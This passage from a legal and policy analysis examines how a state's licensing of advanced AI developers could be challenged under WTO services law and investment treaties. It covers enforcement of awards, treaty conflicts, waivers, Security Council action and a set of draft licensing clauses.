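Few appeals have tested the arrangement. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, describes the process after its first award, which concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. Colombia told members in December 2025, three years after that award, that it had corrected the faults in its procedures. This is slow, but it is more than China has obtained from the United States. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years, so the arrangement may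 matter for any AI licences that governments introduce soon.

### What Antigua won

The gambling dispute illustrates what a small state can gain by winning. After the United States failed to comply, Antigua asked to suspend $3.4 billion a year in American intellectual property rights. The United States put the annual harm at $500,000. In December 2007, WTO arbitrators set the limit at $21 million a year.

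According to *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl 2009), the arbitrators estimated Antigua's lost gambling revenue in two ways. They then reduced both figures, mainly because they counted only betting on horse races, the activity on which the American defence had failed.

| Step (average per year) | Based on total revenue | Based on revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate of the loss | $304 million | $196 million |
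| After allowing for Antigua's falling market share | $164 million | $128 million |
| Horse racing only, at 11% of gambling | $18 million | $14 million |
| After allowing for growth in that segment | $23 million | $18 million |

The average of the two final figures, rounded up, was $21 million. N's home state could face a similar reduction if a panel accepted A's safety case against N's most capable model but not against the rest of N's business. Arbitrators might then count only the rest of the business.

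Antigua had few American services it could restrict without hurting itself, so the WTO let it retaliate by suspending protection of American intellectual property. Members gave final permission in January 2013, almost ten years after Antigua's complaint, according to IP-Watch's *WTO Antigua to retaliate against US by suspending IP rights protection* (2013). Antigua could then have allowed, for example, unlicensed copying of American films up to the limit. It sought a settlement instead, and Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that Antigua had received no payment. An Antiguan official said a deal might take "another generation". American officials had called Antigua's demands extreme and pointed out that the rules do not provide for monetary payments.

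In 2007, the United States began withdrawing its gambling commitment from its Schedule, which required it to compensate affected members. It settled with Australia, Canada, the EU and Japan by making commitments in other services, such as warehousing and technical testing. After losing a case, A could likewise withdraw a commitment on data processing, but it would have to negotiate with every member that claimed to be affected. It would also still be bound by its MFN duty.

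### Tariffs without a ruling

A powerful home state might retaliate without waiting for permission. WTO rules forbid a member from suspending its obligations based on its own finding that another member broke the rules. The United States nevertheless imposes duties after its own investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which targets foreign practices that the United States considers unfair.

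Brazil is now challenging two sets of these duties. The United States imposed a 25% duty on most Brazilian goods after one investigation, and a 12.5% duty after another about forced labour. Consultations failed in September 2026, and on 24 November Brazil asked for a panel, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States objected, as a member may do once. If Brazil asks again, a panel will be set up unless the members, including Brazil, decide by consensus against it. But the United States, unlike Brazil, doesn't belong to the interim arrangement, so it could appeal an unfavourable report and keep the duties.

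If N were American, A might therefore fear tariffs more than a WTO complaint. A 25% duty on $2 billion of A's exports would come to $500 million a year if trade stayed the same, more than N's total estimated loss. American importers would pay the duty, but A's exporters would lose sales or have to cut their prices. A could face the duties even if it had broken no rule and won every legal argument. The American trade investigation that Coupang's investors requested and then dropped might have led to similar pressure on South Korea.

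### Enforcing an investment award

N would not need its government's help to enforce an award. More than 150 states belong to the convention that created ICSID, and each must treat the financial part of an ICSID award like a final judgment of its own courts. Those courts cannot reconsider whether the tribunal was right.

A could ask an ICSID committee to annul the award, but only on five grounds: the tribunal was improperly constituted, it manifestly exceeded its powers, an arbitrator was corrupt, there was a serious breach of a fundamental procedural rule, or the award did not give reasons. An ordinary legal mistake would not be enough.

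Awards made outside ICSID are somewhat easier to resist. A could ask the courts of the country where the arbitration had its legal seat to set the award aside. Courts elsewhere would apply the New York Convention of 1958, under which they may refuse enforcement if, for example:

- the agreement to arbitrate was invalid
- A had no proper opportunity to present its case
- the tribunal decided matters outside its authority
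- a court at the seat had set the award aside
- enforcement would violate the enforcing country's public policy.

A might argue that compensating an unsafe developer offends public policy. Courts generally interpret this ground narrowly, and paying N would not require A to let N's models back onto the market.

Even with a valid award, N would have to find property it could seize. State immunity usually protects embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves, but it gives less protection to property that a state uses commercially. In December 2020, a tribunal awarded the British company Cairn about $1.2 billion against India over a retrospective tax. In July 2021, a French court allowed Cairn to freeze some 20 Indian government properties in Paris. India repealed the tax that August and later refunded about $1 billion. The award and the threat to its property probably influenced India's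 decision, though it also wanted to reassure other foreign investors.

Spain has resisted paying for longer. It has left many awards to renewable energy investors unpaid, and in March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one of them would be unlawful state aid. But unpaid awards can accrue interest. At a simple rate of 5%, an award of $446 million grows by about $22 million a year, slightly more than the annual retaliation Antigua was allowed.

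### Leaving a treaty

A could not quickly end its exposure to claims by leaving the BIT. Most such treaties have a survival clause, which protects existing investments after termination, often for 10 to 20 years. N could still sue over its data centre during that period, but a developer that invested after termination could not.

Italy faced a claim over a decision similar to a licence refusal. It left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors, on 1 January 2016. Later that month, it refused the British company Rockhopper a concession to produce oil offshore. The treaty's survival clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. An ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with an arbitrator's appointment, not because Italy had left the treaty.

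The two states that signed a BIT can agree to cancel its survival clause, but N's home state would have little reason to do so while N had a claim.

### Whether the risk changes what governments do

There is good evidence that breaching WTO law now matters little for the United States. Naidu argues that the United States can absorb the consequences of a breach because of its fiscal and monetary power, and that weaker states can't. The Inflation Reduction Act case supports the claim about the United States. The claim about weaker states is less certain, because Indonesia's appeal over steel shows that a developing country can also block a report.

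The claim is much weaker for disputes between members of the interim arrangement. Pelc's *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* examines countries' trade policies before the arrangement was created and finds that they probably joined mainly to be able to bring challenges. Governments would have little reason to want that ability if they thought rulings were worthless. Türkiye, which is not a member, has so far chosen not to appeal a July 2026 report on its restrictions on Chinese electric cars. Türkiye and China have repeatedly asked for more time to negotiate, so even an unadopted report may have some influence.

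*WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) states that the vast majority of WTO reports lead to compliance. This claim concerns what states do after losing and does not show that the risk of a case deters them from introducing a measure. The record is also a poor guide to the present, because a state that does not intend to comply can now often block the report's adoption by appealing.

Better evidence of deterrence comes from investment law. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would wait for the legal challenges to Australia's plain packaging before introducing its own. It passed its law in 2016, after a tribunal had dismissed Philip Morris's investment claim against Australia but before the WTO panel ruled. This is a documented delay, although New Zealand did not abandon the policy. Uruguay, a smaller economy, kept its tobacco rules throughout the arbitration against it, but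 an American foundation helped pay for its defence.

Research inside governments has produced mixed results. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott interviewed officials in the Canadian province of Ontario and reported in 2016 that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to take account of trade and investment claims. Christine Côté's 2014 study of health, safety and environmental regulation found no observable chilling effect. Both findings can be right, since lawyers may alter a draft without stopping the policy. A proposal that ministers drop may also leave no public trace.

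No study appears to have examined AI licensing. A small state with commercial property abroad probably has the most to lose from an award against it, but the threat of a claim could lead it to improve its licensing procedure rather than give up licensing.

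## How an AI agreement could be written to fit trade and investment law

States can reduce the risk of such cases before anyone applies for a licence. The parties to an AI agreement could word it to reduce conflicts with older treaties, ask WTO members or the UN Security Council for legal protection, and change their investment treaties. State A could also improve its own licensing rule without anyone's consent.

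### What a later treaty can change

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the general rules on conflicts between treaties. Under Article 30, if every party to an earlier treaty joins a later one on the same subject, the later treaty prevails wherever the two are incompatible. If only some of them join, the later treaty prevails among those that did, and the earlier treaty still governs their relations with the rest. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without its consent.

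P's home state and A could therefore try to give their AI agreement priority over the GATS between themselves, but N's home state would keep all its GATS rights. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some parties to a multilateral treaty modify it among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit the change and the change does not affect the other parties' enjoyment of their rights. A rule excluding developers from non-parties fails the second condition, because it takes away access that their home states are entitled to under the GATS.

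Drafters can also weaken an agreement by accident. If a treaty states that it is subject to another treaty, the other treaty prevails. The preamble to the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms states both that the protocol does not change existing obligations and that it is not subordinate to other agreements, so a tribunal could cite either statement.

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had a clearer solution. Article 104 named several environmental treaties and gave their specific trade obligations priority over NAFTA's own rules, provided that a state chose the way to comply that was least inconsistent with those rules. A could ask its trading partners to add the AI agreement to a similar list in their trade agreements with A, but this would protect A only in disputes under those agreements.

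### Peru's bargain with Guatemala

A WTO panel may disregard an agreement between two members to depart from WTO rules. Under its Price Range System, Peru charged extra duties on sugar and some other farm products when world prices fell. In 2011, it signed a free trade agreement with Guatemala providing that "Peru may maintain its Price Range System" and that the agreement would prevail over inconsistent WTO rules. Peru was charging no extra duty at the time. Shaffer and Winters (2017), in *FTA Law in WTO Dispute Settlement*, report that the duty had reached about 25% by April 2013, when Guatemala took the matter to the WTO.

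In *Peru – Agricultural Products*, Peru argued that the panel should interpret WTO law in light of this bargain. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2015, reasoning that interpretation could not turn "shall not maintain" into "may maintain" and that a WTO rule must mean the same thing for every member. It added that the WTO's own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements prevail over Article 41 of the Vienna Convention.

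Peru had a weak case because it had never ratified the free trade agreement, which also contained a clause confirming both countries' WTO rights. The remarks about Article 41 were therefore not essential to the result. Shaffer and Winters criticise them, arguing that in 1994 WTO members did not give up their freedom to change the rules between themselves. They want panels to recognise a clear change between two members if the trade agreement containing it meets the WTO's conditions. Their argument is persuasive for a dispute between A and P's home state, but it does not help A against N's home state, which has not agreed to any change.

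The ruling matters because P's home state might bring a WTO complaint if A revoked P's licence, even if the AI agreement allowed the revocation. The Appellate Body left open whether a state can give up in advance its right to complain, but required any such promise to be clear. The parties should therefore promise expressly not to bring WTO complaints about licence decisions, and create their own tribunal to hear disputes about those decisions. A WTO panel might still accept a complaint, because the Appellate Body suggested that a state can give up the right only for a specific dispute.

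For services, the Appellate Body pointed to Article V of the GATS, which allows members to favour each other in an economic integration agreement. The agreement must have substantial sectoral coverage and must not raise the overall level of barriers to outsiders in the sectors it covers. A treaty about AI alone would be too narrow to qualify. A broad free trade agreement with an AI chapter might qualify. But Article V also extends the agreement's benefits to companies that outsiders have set up in a member's territory, if they do substantive business there. N's subsidiary in A could then claim the same treatment as P.

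### A waiver from WTO members

A waiver could suspend the GATS rights of N's home state even if that state opposed it. WTO members first seek consensus for up to 90 days and may then grant the waiver by a three-quarters majority (Naidu 2026, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*). But in practice they avoid voting, so one determined opponent can usually block a waiver. Each waiver has an expiry date, and members review it annually if it lasts more than a year.

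The best precedent is the waiver for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme that has tried since 2003 to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups out of international trade. Participants trade rough diamonds only with each other. Governments took the scheme to the WTO because of the MFN duty, according to the trade magazine JCK. The waiver covers participants and any other member that joins. Members have renewed it several times, and a request for another extension was on their agenda in December 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024).

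A government may hesitate to request a waiver because the request could look like an admission that its rule is illegal. The Kimberley waiver dealt with this by stating that members had granted it for legal certainty, without deciding whether the trade ban would have breached WTO law. A waiver for AI licences could include the same statement.

The Kimberley scheme resembles an AI agreement that excludes non-parties, because both make access depend on whether the exporter's country participates. But the Kimberley scheme concerns goods, and few governments wanted to defend the trade in conflict diamonds. A waiver that shut American or Chinese developers out of large markets would harm their home states much more, and those states would probably block it. Members would be more likely to accept a waiver for a licensing system open to any developer that met its standard, although such a system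 would have less need for one.

A waiver also gives no protection against investment claims, and it covers only the scheme it describes. According to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024), Russia used the Kimberley Process's consensus rule at a November 2024 meeting in Dubai to block discussion of how its war against Ukraine affected the diamond trade. *Kimberley Process* (2024), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), called this the third failure in a row and noted that the EU had banned Russian diamonds separately, in coordination with the G7. Because Russia belongs to the scheme, the EU would presumably need a defence other than the waiver for its ban, such as the security exception. An AI agreement should let the other parties suspend a state without that state's vote.

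Members could also add the AI agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO treaty, which contains agreements among only some members. Adding an agreement requires consensus, and India argues that only a "trade agreement" qualifies, which might rule out a treaty about safety. The 66 members that concluded an agreement on electronic commerce failed twice in 2025 to get it into Annex 4, then went ahead with it outside the annex. In October 2026, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of that agreement, while the EU defended the decision (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026)).

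The United States has proposed that such groups operate their agreements outside the WTO for perhaps five years before asking to bring them in. Parties to an AI agreement could do this without anyone's permission. But, as Naidu points out, an agreement outside the WTO creates no WTO rights or obligations, so it would give A no defence against N's home state.

### A decision of the Security Council

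The UN Security Council could override both trade and investment treaties. Its binding decisions create obligations under the UN Charter, and Article 103 of the Charter gives those obligations priority over any other international agreement. The GATS security exception would also cover A's compliance with such a decision.

The council would have to find a threat to international peace and then use mandatory language, because a recommendation would not be enough. It could, for example, decide that all states "shall" prevent unlicensed developers from supplying specified systems. If the resolution required licensing but let each state choose the conditions, a tribunal could still ask why A had refused N in particular.

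The UN Security Council has imposed comparable duties before. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. The resolution responded to a general danger rather than a particular war, which makes it a better precedent for AI than most sanctions. The council can also act against a single state. Wasil and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot impose sanctions itself, reported Iran to the council, which then imposed them. An international AI body could make similar referrals.

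A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, can therefore each block any measure against their own companies. The council is more likely to agree on a narrow duty that all five want, such as keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists, than on a general licensing system.

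### Interpretations and changes to Schedules

WTO members could also adopt a binding interpretation of the GATS. The American proposal on security would protect A, but it would equally protect any state that excluded A's developers.

A narrower interpretation would be more useful for licensing. Members could agree, for example, that the "quality of the service" in Article VI includes the safety of people who are not customers. This would interpret the article rather than amend it, because the present wording leaves the point unclear. Members could also agree that an AI incident spreading across borders may be an "emergency in international relations" once independent experts have confirmed how serious it is, though opponents would have more reason to call that a disguised amendment. *International Trade Law in the Age of Data Securitization*, an article about restrictions on data flows, similarly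 recommends that governments develop shared understandings of security concerns, because exceptions alone force a choice between state discretion and predictability.

An interpretation would bind N's home state whether or not it voted in favour, but members have rarely, if ever, used this power. They are aiming for some outcome on WTO reform at the ministerial conference due in 2028, according to Trade β Blog. In October 2026 they were still debating how to organise the talks (WTO (2026)). An amendment to the MFN duty would take effect only if every member accepted it.

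A could also change its own Schedule, as the United States set out to do after losing the gambling case. Article XXI of the GATS requires at least three months' notice. If A and an affected member could not agree on compensation, that member could ask for arbitration. If A ignored the result, that member could withdraw concessions of similar value. The *EU Submission on WTO Reform* calls the equivalent rules for tariffs "cumbersome".

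A could limit what it must give in return by withdrawing as little of its commitment as possible. It might keep data processing open but add that developers of specified advanced models need a licence and that the number of licences is limited. This would answer the market access claim against A's cap of five licences. A could add a national treatment limit in the same way, but neither change would affect the MFN claim or N's rights under the BIT. A would do better to make the changes before refusing N a licence, because a new limit would not excuse an earlier breach.

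### Carve-outs and joint interpretations in investment treaties

The parties to an AI agreement could change the investment treaties among themselves through a single treaty. In 2020, 23 EU states signed one that ended their bilateral investment treaties with one another, including the survival clauses. An AI agreement would only need to remove licence decisions from investor-state arbitration.

One model for such a carve-out is Article 29.5 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which lets a government deny investors the right to bring arbitration claims against tobacco control measures. The government's other treaty duties remain, and another state can still try to enforce them. A similar clause for AI would stop P from suing A over a revoked licence. But it would also leave P without a claim if A revoked the licence to help a minister's friends, unless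 the AI agreement gave developers access to its own tribunal.

The carve-out would not affect N, because N's home state is not a party to the AI agreement. A would have to negotiate with that state separately. That state might agree if it also planned to license developers, since A's investors could otherwise sue it. The two governments could amend the BIT, or issue a joint interpretation stating that a refusal based on published safety criteria and applied in good faith is not an indirect expropriation. The problem in the Peruvian case does not arise, because the two states are the only parties to their BIT.

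In 2001, the members of the North American Free Trade Agreement issued a binding interpretation that tied fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard in customary law. The tribunal already hearing *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* doubted that this was an interpretation rather than an amendment. A and N's home state should therefore agree on their text before A refuses N. If they waited until N had filed a claim, the tribunal hearing it might suspect them of changing the rules to defeat the claim.

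### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better model than the Kimberley Process for dealing with non-parties. From 1990, it required parties to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993, exports to non-parties as well. These bans prevented factories from escaping the controls by moving to a country outside the treaty.

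Under an exception in Article 4(8), parties could trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the protocol's controls and had submitted data to prove it. The restrictions therefore depended on how a country controlled the chemicals, not only on whether it had joined. Every UN member state eventually ratified the protocol. No government brought a GATT or WTO complaint against the trade restrictions, so no panel has decided whether they were lawful.

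This approach suits AI in some respects, because a dangerous model can cause harm far from where its developer trained it, and developers might move to unregulated countries. If A accepted proof of equivalent supervision from N's home state, it would be much harder to argue that A was punishing that state for staying out of the agreement.

Compliance is harder to judge for AI, though. Governments could count tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists knew what those chemicals did to the atmosphere, but regulators have no comparable measure of whether a country controls its AI developers adequately. If the parties judged compliance at a political meeting, they might also delay the decision in order to protect their own companies. An expert body with a deadline and a duty to give reasons would be a better judge.

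The Montreal exception also applied only to whole countries. Under a similar exception, a careful developer in a badly regulated country could not qualify. The Appellate Body's ruling in the shrimp dispute gives A a reason to offer a broader exception. An AI agreement should let N prove its own safety even if its home state cannot prove adequate supervision.

### A new rule for State A

A could replace its present rule with the six clauses below. Each answers particular claims, but none guarantees that A would win.

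| Draft clause | Claims it weakens |
|---|---|
| The regulator shall license every developer that meets the published criteria. There is no limit on the number of licences. | Market access; the investor's argument that A closed a safe business to keep to a quota |
| The criteria shall concern safety and security, apply to domestic and foreign developers alike, and take effect six months after publication. Urgent changes may take effect at once but lapse after six months. | National treatment; licensing rules under Article VI; arbitrary treatment under the BIT |
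| The regulator shall accept reliable tests and inspections by any foreign authority, whether or not its state has joined the AI agreement. Any developer may instead apply for a direct assessment. | MFN; recognition under Article VII |
| A refusal shall identify the criteria the developer failed, summarise the evidence and explain how to reapply. The regulator may withhold details that would endanger security. | Licensing rules; arbitrary discrimination under the general exceptions; unfair procedure under the BIT |
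| A developer may ask an independent tribunal to review a refusal or revocation. The decision remains in force during the review unless the tribunal suspends it. | The GATS duty to provide review; fair and equitable treatment; lack of due process in an expropriation claim |
| An existing business shall have twelve months to correct its failures or close, and may sell or export its equipment. The regulator may suspend dangerous services immediately. | Indirect expropriation; fair and equitable treatment; the amount of damages |

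Removing the cap would give the regulator more work. If it has 40 evaluators and each assessment occupies eight of them for three months, it can complete 20 assessments a year. If 30 developers apply on the same day, the last will wait 18 months for a result. A could charge fees to pay for more staff, but if it cannot recruit them, the queue will limit entry much as the cap did. The regulator should then set the order by date of application or by risk, without regard to nationality. If A mainly wants to limit the total amount of advanced AI development, it could limit the computing power used for training, which Article XVI arguably allows.

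Published criteria help a developer prepare, but they can also help it train a model to pass the test without becoming safer. A can reduce this problem by publishing the dangers it tests for and the results it requires while keeping the test questions secret. The six months' notice may be too long when developers release new models every few months, so the regulator needs a power to make urgent changes. If the regulator used this power routinely, N could argue that the criteria were no longer predictable.

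Accepting foreign supervision saves time but exposes A to lenient regulators abroad. A could repeat a sample of those regulators' tests and stop accepting results from any regulator whose work proved unreliable. The parties would also lose leverage, because a state could obtain market access for its developers without joining the AI agreement. Wasil and colleagues note that the agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons help member states with peaceful uses of the technology. The parties could likewise give states a reason to join by sharing safety research, testing tools and warnings about attacks.

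Written reasons can reveal how to evade a test, and outside review can delay urgent action. A could let the tribunal examine secret evidence while a security-cleared lawyer represents the developer. This protects intelligence better than open proceedings, but N could still complain that it never saw the case against it. The refusal would stay in force during the review, so a slow tribunal would harm N more than it would harm public safety. A short deadline for the tribunal's decision would protect both N and public safety.

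The transition period poses the most obvious safety risk, because a model that failed the test might stay on the market for another year. To reduce that risk, the regulator could block the most dangerous functions immediately and let N continue the rest of its business. In the earlier example, N lost $446 million when it had to close at once. If it could operate normally for one more year, earn its expected $120 million and then sell its assets for the same $150 million, its loss would fall to about $355 million at a 12% discount rate. The saving would be smaller if N's chips lost value during the year or the regulator suspended its most profitable service.
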